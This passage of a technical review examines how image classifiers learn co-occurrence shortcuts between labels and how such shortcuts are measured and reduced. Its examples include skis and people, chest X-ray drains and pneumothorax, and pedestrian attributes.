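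| | Exclusive test set | Co-occurring test set |
|---|---|---|
| Images with skis | 9 | 984 |
| Images without skis | 39,511 | 39,511 |
| Correct reports | 7.2 | 787.2 |
| False reports | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| Precision | 15% | 95% |

The classifier makes the same false reports in both test sets, but in the exclusive set they far outnumber the few correct ones, which lowers precision. Average precision is an average of precision values, so it would differ greatly between the sets even though the classifier does not use the person.

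The rarity of exclusive images doesn't fully explain the low scores on them. For skis, the standard classifier's average precision was 2.8 on the exclusive set and 91.5 on the co-occurring set. One of Singh and colleagues' remedies raised the 2.8 to 27.0 on the same nine images, so a better classifier could score much higher despite their rarity. Labels with similar numbers of images in each group provide a cleaner comparison. The test data contain 1,514 images of cups without a dining table and 1,449 with one, and the standard classifier scored 33.0 on the first group and 68.1 on the second. For clocks, it scored 49.6 on 840 images without a building and 84.5 on 835 with one. Toasters scored higher without a ceiling (7.6) than with one (5.0), although these scores come from only 44 and 30 images.

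A measure that doesn't depend on how common a label is, such as AUC or recall, removes the effect of rarity. Rarity therefore doesn't explain the DeepFashion gap, because top-3 recall uses only images that have the attribute. But nine images are too few for a precise estimate with any measure. If a classifier finds seven of the nine exclusive ski images, the 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 40% to 97%.

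The cup and clock gaps still don't prove that the classifier relies on tables and buildings, because exclusive images can differ in the label's appearance as well as its co-occurrence. Singh and colleagues note that most pictures of skateboards with people share similar viewpoints, while pictures of skateboards alone vary more. Their examples of missed objects include objects in dim pictures and tiny, distant microwaves. A cup without a table might also be smaller or partly hidden.

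In Animals with Attributes, the two groups can show different species because annotators labelled whole species instead of individual images, and the test images cover only ten species. For "hunter", "plains" and "meat", the exclusive group contains exactly 310 images in each case, probably all of the same species. A low score on that group may mean only that the classifier performs poorly on that species.

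Singh and colleagues also varied the share of exclusive images in each biased label's training data, keeping the number of images per label fixed. The standard classifier did poorly on exclusive test images when this share was 5%, and better when it was 25%. But extra exclusive images both weaken the co-occurrence and add viewpoints, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### Error rates with and without the companion

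Another way to avoid the effect of rarity is to calculate a separate error rate for each combination of labels. Plumb and colleagues divide the test images into four groups: those with both objects, only the target, only the companion, and neither. They define two gaps:

- The recall gap is the true positive rate with the companion minus the true positive rate without it.
- The hallucination gap is the false positive rate with the companion minus the false positive rate without it.

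The COCO classifier detected tennis rackets in 86.6% of the racket images that included people and 41.2% of those that didn't, a recall gap of 45.4 points. The hallucination gap was only 0.5 points, but every false positive came from an image with people. A false positive rate of 0.5% would produce 50 false positives in 10,000 images of people without rackets.

Xie and colleagues also calculated their conditional rates for all COCO pairs with a co-occurrence probability above 0.2. Unlike the two gaps, these rates include no comparison with images that lack the companion.

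Both gaps depend on the threshold. Suppose a classifier scores every racket without a person between 0.4 and 0.5, and every racket with a person above 0.5. The recall gap is then 100 points at a threshold of 0.5 and zero at 0.4. For rare labels, Plumb and colleagues therefore measure the gap at every level of recall and average its absolute value.

The four groups still contain different photographs, so differences in viewpoint and size also affect these gaps. A gap can also reflect correct use of the training data's statistics, as with the blurred smiling face.

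### A range of label correlations

The error rates for the four groups also predict how well a classifier would do if the labels were correlated differently. If a share r of the racket images includes a person, the classifier's recall for rackets, in percent, is 86.6r + 41.2(1 − r).

| Share of racket images with a person | Expected recall |
|---|---|
| 99%, as in COCO-Stuff | 86.1% |
| 50% | 63.9% |
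| 10% | 45.7% |

Accuracy works in the same way. Suppose each label appears in half of the images, and the two labels agree in a share p of them. If A is the average of the accuracies in the two groups where the labels agree and D is the average in the two groups where they differ, then

accuracy = pA + (1 − p)D

Accuracy plotted against p is a straight line with slope A − D, which equals half the sum of the recall gap and the hallucination gap. The line is flat for a classifier that ignores the companion if the attribute looks the same in all four groups. A classifier that copies the companion has an accuracy of p. In the earlier example of smiles and glasses, the classifier that used only the visual evidence has an accuracy of 83.3% at every p, so the copying rule is more accurate only when p is above 0.833.

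Plumb and colleagues use a balanced distribution as their main test. It keeps the frequency of the target unchanged and puts the companion in half of the images with the target and half of those without it, so the companion carries no information about the target. They also draw subsets of COCO with a chosen correlation, set by p, to control how strongly the training data encourages a shortcut. With p = 0.9, for example, a set of 200 images has 90 with both objects, 90 with neither, 10 with only the target and 10 with only the companion.

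Reweighting assumes that each group will look the same in use as it did in the test, which is the definition of correlation shift. It also magnifies sampling error. According to Kim and colleagues, COCO-Stuff's test images include 1,180 that show a racket with a person and 10 that show a racket without one. To estimate recall for an even split, researchers must count each of those 10 images as much as 118 of the others. Average precision depends on the ranking of all the images together, so researchers have to recalculate it from a weighted ranking and cannot average the values for the groups.

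### Editing the image

In a counterfactual edit, the researcher changes one thing in an image and checks which predictions change. Unlike a comparison between different photographs, this keeps the viewpoint, lighting and size of the remaining objects the same, so in an ideal edit only the edited feature can explain a different prediction. Three edits test for a co-occurrence shortcut.

| Edit | Result if the classifier recognises the attribute | Result if it infers the attribute |
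|---|---|---|
| Remove the companion, keep the attribute | Still reports the attribute | Stops reporting it |
| Remove the attribute, keep the companion | Stops reporting the attribute | Still reports it |
| Add the companion to an image with neither | Reports only the companion | Also reports the attribute |

Plumb and colleagues used COCO's object outlines to cover every person in images that contained both a person and a tennis racket. The classifier's answer for "tennis racket" changed in 63% of these images. They repeated the measurement for every pair of labels and ranked the pairs by how often the answer changed. This method can also reveal negative associations, such as the one between cats and ties.

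Editing an image can also show that a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect a score, is misleading. In one of Plumb and colleagues' pictures, the map suggested that the person had little effect on the classifier's score for the racket. But the classifier missed the racket once they removed the person, and it still predicted a racket when they removed the racket instead. Kim and colleagues had a similar difficulty with class activation maps, which show how much each region contributes to a label's score. Two classifiers' maps looked much alike even on pictures that only one of them classified correctly.

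The main risk is that the edit changes something else. Plumb and colleagues covered the people with grey boxes, which are rare in ordinary photographs and may also hide the hand on the racket. If the 63% change rate and the 86.6% recall describe similar images, and most of the changes were from "racket" to "no racket", recall after the edit was only about 24%. That is below the 41.2% for natural pictures of rackets without people, so the boxes may have caused some of the drop. A useful control would cover an equal area containing neither object.

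Photographing the scene with and without the object gives a cleaner comparison. For *ObjectDrop* (2024), professional photographers used a tripod to take 2,500 such pairs. Camera position, lighting and background are almost identical within each pair, and the object's shadow and reflection disappear along with it. *ObjectDrop* used the pairs to train an image editor, but the same procedure would work for testing a classifier. It is slow, however, and impossible for many attributes, such as pneumonia, that a photographer cannot remove.

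For medical images, researchers can use an image generator instead. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses one with a text prompt to add a finding to a real chest X-ray, then uses the edited scans to look for shortcuts in X-ray classifiers. A radiologist and a radiology resident checked 800 edited scans. For six of the eight findings, the requested finding appeared in 89% to 99% of the scans. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 92% of the scans meant to show fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of those meant to show other findings. An enlarged heart alongside fluid in the lungs makes medical sense, since heart trouble often causes the fluid.

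These additions can look like a shortcut in the classifier. Suppose a prompt for pneumonia also adds an enlarged heart to 40% of previously normal scans. A perfect classifier would then correctly raise its average probability of an enlarged heart by 40 percentage points across those scans. The test therefore has to compare the classifier's answers with what radiologists see in the edited scans. Cooke and colleagues also warn that the generator may make changes that radiologists cannot see but a classifier can detect. Passing a scan through the generator without requesting a finding would help measure this effect.

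### Dependence on distant regions

If an attribute has a known location in the image, researchers can test whether changes elsewhere affect its prediction, without having to suspect a particular co-occurring attribute. Raman and colleagues define three such tests, each of which averages its result over the attributes. In these tests, gⱼ(x) is the predicted probability of attribute j in image x.

1. **Masking** is the covering test that produced the earlier results for shapes, COCO objects and birds.
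2. **Leakage** is the largest possible value of |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)| when x′ matches x inside attribute j's region and can differ anywhere else.
3. **Intervention** is the largest value of |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)| when x′ is another real image with the same correct answer for attribute j.

In the masking test on COCO, Raman and colleagues cover the rectangle around an object and skip pairs of attributes whose regions overlap. Skipping these pairs prevents them from covering the target by accident, but it excludes many of the most likely shortcuts, since a person holding a racket usually overlaps with the racket.

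Leakage measures the worst case, and the image that produces it may not resemble any the classifier will ever process. Leakage is also high for the uncorrelated shapes, so it is not evidence of a co-occurrence shortcut.

Intervention uses only real images, but these can also differ inside the attribute's region. If a bird's tail is clear in one picture and blurred in another, the predictions may differ even if the classifier uses only the tail. Raman and colleagues found that the measure fell when the training data contained more combinations of attributes. With half of the available combinations, it was 0.06 for synthetic shapes and 0.14 for both birds and COCO objects. Training on more combinations might reduce reliance on other attributes or make the classifier more accurate in general, and either would lower the measure.

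None of the three tests helps with an attribute that belongs to the whole image, such as the "retro" style of a dress, because there is nothing outside the attribute's region to change.

### Searching for unexpected associations

Most of these tests can detect only companions that have labels. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches for associations nobody has listed. It examines vision-language models, which score how well an image matches a piece of text. Given images of people and the query "person", for example, the tool works in four steps.

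1. A captioning model describes every image.
2. A language model extracts objects and descriptions from the captions, and the tool merges those with the same meaning.
3. The vision-language model ranks the images by how well they match the query.
4. For each extracted item, the tool subtracts its share of all the images from its share of the top-ranked images.

Among the faces one model ranked highest for the query "person", "Asian woman" was 18.7 percentage points more common than in the whole collection, and "smiling" was 12.3 points more common. Parent and colleagues repeated the search on a second collection of faces. Of the 15 associations they could compare across the models they tested, 14 had the same direction in both collections.

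Captioning models make mistakes, but Parent and colleagues prove that these need not reverse the result. If the captioner mentions an item in a share α of the images that contain it and a share β of those that don't, the expected difference is

observed difference = (α − β) × true difference

The direction is therefore right as long as α is greater than β. The proof assumes that α and β are the same for the top-ranked images as for the whole collection, which may not be true. Suppose 20% of the images in each group contain a cabinet, but the top-ranked images are clearer. The captioner never invents a cabinet, and it mentions 90% of the cabinets in the top-ranked images and 60% of those in the whole collection. The tool would then find cabinets in 18% of the top-ranked images and 12% of the whole collection. This 6-point difference would exceed the tool's usual reporting threshold of 5 points,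 although the true difference is zero.

Even a real difference shows only an association. Images with cabinets might rank highly for "TV" because they show larger televisions, and not because the cabinets affect the score. The same search could be applied to a multi-label classifier by ranking all the images of skis by their "skis" score. The results would suggest which co-occurring objects to test with edited images.

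| Test | Data needed | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Bias ratio | Labelled images with and without the companion | Very few exclusive images, and companions that appear together |
| mAP on exclusive and co-occurring test sets | The same, plus images without the target | Rarity of exclusive images |
| Recall and hallucination gaps | Labelled images of all four combinations | Differences in viewpoint, size and visibility |
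| Range of label correlations | The same four groups, with enough images in each | Changes in appearance that accompany the new correlation |
| Counterfactual edits | Object outlines, paired photographs or an image generator | Other changes made by the edit |
| Changes to distant regions | The location of each attribute, or many real images for the intervention test | Unfamiliar images, or differences in the attribute itself |
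| Search for unexpected associations | Images of one concept and a captioning model | Caption errors and image differences that vary with rank |

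## What happens in new scenes and new populations

Classifiers often do worse on images from a new place, but few studies of new scenes, people and hospitals isolate correlation shift, because most change several things at once.

### Objects in unusual surroundings

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, tested object detectors, which name the objects in a picture and draw a box around each. They cut an object out of one COCO photograph, pasted it into another and moved it around. The detector often missed an elephant pasted into a living room, and in one position labeled it a chair. It also missed a cup and a book that it had detected before the elephant was added, and changed its label for a chair to "couch".

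They measured this effect in 29 images. For each position of the pasted object, they matched the detector's boxes before and after the edit and averaged their overlap, where 1 means no change. The average fell below 0.5 in 20.6% of positions. When they counted only positions where the pasted object covered no other object, the figure was 4.5%. Much of the disruption therefore came from the pasted object partly hiding others.

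Even the 4.5% has several possible causes besides co-occurrence. Pasting leaves sharp edges that ordinary photographs lack. Detectors also discard a box if it overlaps a higher-scoring one, so a change to one box can affect others further away. Real photographs of unusual scenes, such as those in the UnRel collection, do not have these edges.

Two further tests by Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that co-occurrence is not the only cause. In the first, they copied an object to another position in the same picture. This added no new combination of labels, but errors still occurred, such as a cow's foot being labelled a remote control near a television. In the second, they took a partly visible cat that a detector had labelled a zebra. Erasing everything outside the cat's bounding box did not correct the label, but also erasing the other pixels inside the box did. Filling the area outside the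 box with random noise, which contains no companion object, changed the label to "dog". One other result, in which a detector reported a person near a pasted keyboard, does look like a co-occurrence shortcut.

Newer studies test vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) built a test from COCO pictures with two kinds of difficult object. They used a language model to help find objects that are present but hard to recognise in their surroundings, and CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to help find objects that would suit the scene but are absent. They tested 18 vision-language models and two detectors, and found significantly worse recognition when objects and scenes did not match. The vision-language models missed unexpected objects and named expected ones that were not there.

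The test varies how well an object suits its scene, not how often two labels appeared together in the models' training data. CLIP may also rate an absent object as plausible because the picture contains something that looks like it. If a model labels a stool as a chair, the cause is resemblance rather than co-occurrence.

*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) found that vision-language models make a similar error with parts of objects, often reporting an essential part as visible after its removal. Removing the part corresponds to the edit that removes an attribute and keeps its companion. The link between a part and its whole is unusually strong, since nearly every chair has legs. However, a vision-language model can also learn this link from text, so the error may not come from the image features that a classifier would use.

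### New pedestrians

The surveillance cameras used to build pedestrian attribute datasets often record the same person many times. In *Rethinking of Pedestrian Attribute Recognition*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2021) examined two of these datasets, PETA and RAP2, whose creators had split the images at random into training and test sets. They found that 57.7% of PETA's test images and at least 31.5% of RAP2's show a person who also appears in the training images. Some of these images are almost identical, because the RAP2 cameras recorded 15 frames a second. A classifier can therefore score well by remembering what particular people were wearing.

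To remove this overlap, Jia and colleagues created new splits called PETAzs and RAPzs, where "zs" stands for "zero-shot". They assigned people at random to training, validation and test sets in a ratio of about 3:1:1. They accepted a split only if each attribute was equally common in the three sets to within three percentage points. PETAzs has 11,241 training images and 3,933 test images, and RAPzs has 17,062 and 4,928.

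The next table gives the mean accuracy of five methods. This measure averages the true positive and true negative rates for each attribute, so guessing gives 50%. The plain network is a ResNet-50, and the other four methods add components to it.

| Method | PETA | PETAzs | RAP2 | RAPzs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 84.4 | 71.6 | 79.2 | 72.3 |
| MsVAA | 84.4 | 71.5 | 78.3 | 72.0 |
| VAC | 83.6 | 71.9 | 79.2 | 73.7 |
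| ALM | 85.1 | 73.0 | 79.8 | 74.3 |
| JLAC | 86.0 | 73.6 | 79.2 | 76.4 |

JLAC is the only one of the five with a graph of relations between attributes. If learned co-occurrence were the main reason for the lower scores, we might expect JLAC to lose the most. It lost 12.4 points on PETA, where the others lost 11.7 to 12.8, and only 2.9 points on RAP2, where the others lost 5.5 to 6.9.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *A Solution to Co-occurrence Bias*, argue that co-occurrence does play a part, because a classifier that memorises the training correlations has an advantage on the original splits that it loses on the new ones. About one in six of the correlations between attributes differs by at least 0.1 between the training and test sets of PETAzs.

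A simple calculation suggests that this effect is too small to explain most of the fall. If two attributes are equally common and have a correlation of r, a classifier that predicts one by copying the other has a mean accuracy of (1 + r)/2. A drop of 0.1 in the correlation would lower this classifier's mean accuracy by five points, even though it relies entirely on the companion. Five in six of the correlations changed by less than 0.1, and because people were assigned at random, some probably rose. A classifier that combines several companions could lose more, but the plain network lost 12.8 points on average over all attributes.

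The fall in scores is better explained by the original test sets including people who also appear in training. Jia and colleagues report that scores on PETAzs are close to scores on the original PETA test images of people who do not appear in training. They suggest that the fall is larger on PETA than on RAP2 because PETA combines ten smaller collections, so new people often appear in new surroundings, while RAP2 comes from a single scene.

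How often two labels appear together can differ more between collections than within one. Zhou and colleagues compare PETA with PA100K, a collection recorded mostly in summer. Short sleeves and trousers tend not to appear together in PA100K but do so much more often in PETA. A classifier that learned the PA100K pattern could miss one of the two garments in an image that shows both. Zhou and colleagues also found that a network's last-layer weights for attributes such as "hat" and "short sleeves" followed the correlations in its training labels, which shows that the network can store such patterns. They did not measure how many errors these patterns cause in the other collection.

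*Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2024) compared 17 methods on a random split and on a split where the training and test images come from different domains. Their mean accuracy was 69.4% to 78.8% on the random split and 52.8% to 63.2% on the cross-domain split. Each method lost between 12.3 and 18.8 points, and several ended up close to chance. The paper's own method, which adds a large language model, fell from 80.1% to 66.3%. Cameras, lighting and clothes can also change between domains, so these results do not isolate the effect of changes in label co-occurrence.

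### One finding added to a normal chest X-ray

Cooke and colleagues used their edited X-rays both for training and as a stress test. For the test, they took scans with no recorded finding, added one of six findings, and measured how a classifier's predictions for the other five changed. The six were an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs, fluid around the lungs, pneumonia, a hernia and a lung mass. Because classifiers use the probability scale differently, the team converted each prediction to a percentile of that classifier's predictions for the whole collection, then took the median change.

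In all four classifiers, adding any one finding changed the predictions for all the others.

| Classifier | Training scans | Response to an added finding |
|---|---|---|
| TorchXRayVision, all collections | NIH, MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and PadChest | Strong changes for every finding after adding a mass, an enlarged heart, or fluid in or around the lungs |
| TorchXRayVision, NIH only | NIH | Weaker changes |
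| ElixrB | MIMIC-CXR and private collections from India and Illinois | Strong changes, of 58 to 75 percentile points for pneumonia and fluid in the lungs |
| Ark+ | Six public collections | Smallest changes overall, but a lung mass raised the other findings by 20 to 58 points |

A percentile can rise without producing a false diagnosis. Fluid in the lungs appears in 7.1% of the MIMIC-CXR scans. If a classifier reported fluid only in the highest-scoring 7.1%, it would still answer "absent" after a rise from the 20th to the 78th percentile. The test therefore detects dependence on other findings but does not measure how many errors that dependence would cause.

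The conclusions also depend on the quality of the edits. The two radiology readers from the earlier check judged 745 of the 800 edited scans (93%) realistic. They noticed a condition outside the eight under study in only 20 scans. But each reader assessed a different half of the scans, and there were no real scans among them, which may have made the judgements too favourable. Cooke and colleagues left emphysema and lung nodules out of the stress test because the readers found them in only 76% and 70% of the scans that should have shown them.

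The more serious weakness is that, for most findings, the editor added an unrequested enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the scans. Using the median gives some protection, because if 40% of the scans gain an enlarged heart, a perfect classifier's average prediction for enlarged heart rises but the median change is zero. This protection fails for fluid in the lungs, where nearly all the edits also showed an enlarged heart, and it may fail for other findings if the editor slightly enlarges many other hearts. Changes in the hernia prediction are stronger evidence of a shortcut, because the editor seldom added medically unrelated conditions.

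### Other diseases as predictors of error

In *CheXbreak*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2021) looked for a similar dependence in unedited scans. They tested ten high-ranking models from a public competition on 700 X-ray studies labelled by radiologists. For each model and each of five target findings, they used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of an error change when other findings are present.

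A collapsed lung predicted errors about fluid around the lungs in five of the ten models, and support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, did so in four. Fluid in the lungs predicted errors about an enlarged heart in two models, multiplying the odds by 2.8 and 2.2. By chance alone, a given finding would pass the study's significance threshold in about one model in twenty. Results in four or five of ten models are therefore more convincing than those in one or two, although the models were all tested on the same scans and may share chance errors.

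A patient's total number of other conditions did not predict errors, so the results do not simply reflect sicker patients. But another disease can cause an error without any learned co-occurrence, for example by hiding the target condition or changing how it looks. The analysis also counts missed findings and false ones together. Because the scans come from the same source as the models' training data, the analysis shows that errors depend on which other conditions are present in a familiar population, but not what happens when co-occurrence changes.

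### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

Pneumothorax, or a collapsed lung, occurs when air enters the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. In a 2020 study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a network trained on the NIH collection had an AUC of 0.940 for pneumothorax cases with drains and 0.770 for those without.

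*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with networks trained on CheXpert. The largest training set had 24,000 scans, half of them with pneumothorax. Each test used 300 scans with pneumothorax and 300 without.

| Test scans | AUC with drains | AUC without drains |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| NIH | 0.81 | 0.66 |

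When the network moved from CheXpert to NIH, it lost about 4 points on cases with drains and 11 on cases without. We would expect this if the network used drains, since a drain looks much the same in any hospital. More training data did little to close the gap, which on the NIH scans was 17 points with 4,000 training scans and 16 with 24,000.

None of the 300 scans without pneumothorax showed a drain, so a network that detected only drains would score 1 in the test with drains and 0.5 in the test without them. The design clearly shows reliance on drains, but it cannot measure how often the network reports pneumothorax in patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax. Pneumothorax patients with and without drains may also differ in other ways, such as the size of the air pocket.

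Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a much smaller gap. They kept the image network of MedCLIP, a medical vision-language model, fixed and trained simple classifiers on the features from 17 points inside it. On NIH scans, the final classifier had an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

This does not show that the newer model relies less on drains, because the test is different. Here both groups include scans without pneumothorax, so the first AUC compares patients who all have drains. If a classifier added the same amount to the score of every scan with a drain, the ranking within that group would not change, and neither would the AUC. To detect this effect, the test would have to compare patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax with patients who have pneumothorax but no drain.

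The drain labels also limit the result. For scans without pneumothorax, these labels came from another network, which marked a drain in 46% of those scans. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images and found a visible drain in three that were labelled "no drain". They also found that the classifier's confidence in scans with pneumothorax rose sharply only in the later layers, a pattern earlier work had found for small, localised shortcuts. But a collapsed lung is also localised, so a classifier that recognised it correctly might show the same rise.

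CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR include drains under a broad "support devices" label, so a classifier trained on all their labels can learn a label-to-label shortcut from devices to pneumothorax. The NIH collection has no such label, so the drain is an unlabelled cue there. It was also unlabelled for the networks of Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, which were trained to predict only pneumothorax.

### Changing only the correlation

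The clearest evidence about correlation shift comes from Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*. They used scans from 1,296 hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and trained networks to recognise heart failure. In one training set, heart failure was perfectly correlated with a patient attribute such as sex. In another set of similar size and with a similar rate of heart failure, the two were uncorrelated. They tested both networks on the same 111 cases, in which the two were also uncorrelated. Because the test cases were identical, differences in cameras or patients between hospitals cannot explain any difference in the networks' performance.

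They ran the same experiment with pneumonia in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, using 1,000 test cases in each. The table gives the AUC when the attribute was sex.

| Collection and diagnosis | Sex uncorrelated in training | Sex perfectly correlated in training |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients, heart failure | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| MIMIC-CXR, pneumonia | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| CheXpert, pneumonia | 0.82 | 0.63 |

These numbers also help to separate outdated statistics from over-reliance. Suppose a network still recognises the disease but always ranks one sex above the other. If men and women each make up half of the test cases, half of the pairs that the AUC compares contain two people of the same sex. The network orders those pairs with its usual AUC, a. In the other pairs it goes by sex alone, which is right half the time. The overall AUC is then

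(a + 0.5)/2

With a = 0.81, this gives about 0.66, which matches the value for heart failure. The network may therefore still recognise heart failure within each sex. If so, adjusting its output for the new population could restore much of its accuracy. The heart failure estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 111 cases. For MIMIC-CXR, the formula gives 0.64, well above the actual 0.53, so that network seems to have learned little about pneumonia itself.

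Performance also fell when the attribute was age, body mass index, race, insurance or marital status. It did not fall for pacemakers, although a network trained to detect pacemakers had an AUC of 0.97. Only 9% of the patients had one, so the experiment may have been too small to reveal an effect.

The networks had no output for sex or age, so these shortcuts relied on unlabeled cues. The training correlation was also perfect, and a weaker one would probably do less damage. Within those limits, the experiment shows that a change in correlation alone can cause a large drop in performance.

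### Pooling scans from several hospitals

Training on data from several hospitals can create new associations, because diseases are more common in some collections than in others. This can happen even if the training weakens the associations particular to any one hospital. The percentages below come from the scans that Cooke and colleagues used.

| Finding | NIH | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | PadChest |
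|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 2.4 | 21.1 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Pneumonia | 0.9 | 19.8 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.4 | 7.1 | 5.8 | 0.9 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 10.0 | 16.1 | 27.4 | 7.1 |

Suppose that a researcher combines 10,000 scans from NIH with 10,000 from MIMIC-CXR, and that pneumonia and an enlarged heart are independent within each collection. About 2 NIH scans and 418 MIMIC-CXR scans would show both findings, 420 in total. If the findings were independent in the combined data, only 243 scans would show both. Pooling has made them dependent, since a scan with pneumonia probably comes from MIMIC-CXR, where enlarged hearts are also common. A network that can recognise the source of a scan can use that source as evidence for both findings.

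The stress test provides some indirect evidence of such an effect. The two TorchXRayVision classifiers have the same design, but the one trained on four collections responded more strongly to unrelated findings than the one trained only on NIH. However, the larger training set also has more patients with several diseases, so some of its extra correlations may exist within each hospital. The editing tool could also affect the comparison, because its generator learned from MIMIC-CXR, which only the four-collection classifier had also seen. A cleaner experiment would compare classifiers trained on the same pooled hospitals, with and without equal disease rates. Zech and colleagues balanced pneumonia rates across hospitals in a 2018 study, but Jabbour and colleagues doubt that this is practical for many hospitals at once.

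Pooling also improved the detection of some conditions. On NIH scans, the classifier trained on four collections had an AUC of 0.97 for hernias and 0.82 for fluid in the lungs, compared with 0.88 and 0.77 for the NIH-only classifier. A model can become better at recognising a disease and still respond more to other diseases that often occur with it.

### Missed attributes and invented companions

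When co-occurrence weakens, a classifier that relies on it misses attributes that appear without their usual companions and reports companions that are absent. If both labels stay equally common, as in the earlier example of smiles and glasses, the number of images where each error can occur grows by the same amount.

The numbers of missed and false detections can still be very different. Suppose a correlation shift replaced 1,000 pictures showing both a racket and a person with pictures of a racket alone, and 1,000 pictures showing neither with pictures of a person alone. Based on the two gaps given earlier, the tennis racket classifier of Plumb and colleagues would miss 454 more rackets but falsely detect only 5 more.

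In medicine, missed findings and invented findings affect different patients. A pneumothorax without a drain may not have been treated yet, so a classifier that relies on drains misses some of the patients who most need a diagnosis. An invented finding affects a patient who already has another disease, and it may lead to unnecessary tests or the wrong treatment. If the classifier has learned to associate heart failure with age, it will tend to miss the disease in younger patients and falsely report it in older ones.

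Police and other users search surveillance images for a person by pedestrian attributes. Women and hats seldom appear together in PA100K, so a classifier trained on it might fail to detect a hat on a woman. A search for a woman in a hat could then fail to find her, which would harm whoever is looking for her, or the woman herself if she is missing. If the classifier instead labels a bareheaded man as wearing a hat, he may turn up in a search for somebody else.

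## Training on rare combinations, split features and edited images

Developers can discourage co-occurrence shortcuts by limiting which features each label uses, by giving more weight to images where a label appears without the label that usually accompanies it, or by generating more such images. None of these methods measures whether the features behind two labels are statistically independent.

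### Groups of attributes that share features

Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman (2014), in *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share*, trained linear classifiers on hand-designed features, such as colour and texture histograms for different parts of an image. If most brown animals in the training images are furry, a classifier for "brown" may rely on texture instead of colour. To discourage this, they sorted the attributes by meaning into groups, such as colours, textures and shapes, and added a penalty to the classification loss:

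λ × (sum over every feature d and every group g of √(Σ w(d, m)²))

Here w(d, m) is the weight of feature d in the classifier for attribute m, the inner sum runs over the attributes in group g, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the classifier for one colour gives a feature weight 1, the penalty is 1. If the classifiers for nine colours in the same group all give it weight 1, the penalty is √9 = 3 instead of 9, or a third per colour. A texture feature that helps only "brown" still adds 1 to the penalty at the same weight. The penalty also pushes weights to exactly zero when they contribute little, so the classifier for "brown" tends to keep colour features and drop texture features.

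Jayaraman and colleagues describe the groups as competing for features, but the penalty is calculated separately for each group and then summed. If "brown" and "furry" use the same feature with weight 1, the penalty is 2, the same as if they used two different features. In the experiments each attribute belonged to only one group, and the classification loss also adds up separate terms for each attribute, so training each group alone with the same λ would produce the same classifiers. The penalty separates "brown" from "furry" only indirectly, by encouraging colours to share features with other colours.

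The table compares this method with separately trained classifiers. "Unusual" images show an attribute that differs from what is typical of the class, such as the color of an albino elephant when most elephants are grey. The Animals with Attributes dataset has no test on unusual images because its labels describe whole species.

| Collection | Test images | Separate classifiers, mAP | Grouped attributes, mAP |
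|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | New species | 18.4 | 21.1 |
| CUB birds | Familiar species, unusual images | 27.1 | 29.6 |
| CUB birds | Familiar species, all images | 23.7 | 26.5 |
| Animals with Attributes | New species | 53.7 | 55.0 |
| Animals with Attributes | Familiar species, all images | 66.9 | 64.8 |
| Everyday objects | New classes | 27.3 | 29.9 |
| Everyday objects | Familiar classes, unusual images | 28.5 | 33.2 |
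| Everyday objects | Familiar classes, all images | 37.7 | 30.2 |

For animals and everyday objects, grouping helped on new classes and hurt on familiar ones, as we would expect if it weakened shortcuts. The 7.5-point loss on familiar objects is larger than either gain in that collection, though Jayaraman and colleagues call the losses mild. For birds, scores rose on all three tests, so sharing features may simply have produced better classifiers. The method's failures were often on blurred images or very small objects, where co-occurring attributes would have been useful evidence.

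*Multi-task CNN Model for Attribute Prediction* (2016) adapted the penalty to neural networks. Deep features are harder to group by meaning because they are not sorted into colour and texture. When Singh and colleagues applied the 2014 method to deep features from Animals with Attributes, it scored 1.0 point below the standard classifier on the exclusive test set. In the replication by Kim and colleagues, it scored 1.1 points above the standard classifier.

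### Separating two activation maps

Singh and colleagues proposed two remedies. Both continue training a standard classifier and treat its 20 biased pairs differently from other labels. Neither needs annotations of where objects are.

For training images with both labels of a pair, the first remedy multiplies the two labels' class activation maps location by location and adds the products to the loss. This overlap term is high when the network uses the same part of the image for both labels.

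For example, suppose an image has three locations: the skis, the person and the sky. The map for "person" is (0, 1, 0), and the map for "skis" is (0.3, 0.7, 0), so the overlap is 0.7. Moving the "skis" map entirely onto the skis, (1, 0, 0), reduces the overlap to zero, but so does moving it onto the sky, (0, 0, 1).

To prevent the maps from drifting like this, a second term, the regulariser, adds up the absolute differences between the new maps and those of the original classifier. The full loss is

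L = binary cross-entropy + 0.1 × overlap + 0.01 × regulariser

In the example, moving the "skis" map onto the skis adds 1.4 to the regulariser, while moving it onto the sky adds 2.0. The increase is smaller for the skis only because the original map already gave them some weight. If the original map were entirely on the person, both moves would add 2.0, so the regulariser is least useful where the shortcut is strongest.

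Kim and colleagues found that with the original weight of 0.01, the maps shrank to small spots far from the objects. Exclusive mAP was 24.6, compared with 23.9 for their standard classifier. A weight of 0.1 raised it to 26.9, but much larger weights made the method less effective. The overlap loss cannot separate labels that occupy the same pixels, such as a person and a shirt, and it does not suit attributes without a clear location.

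### Splitting the features

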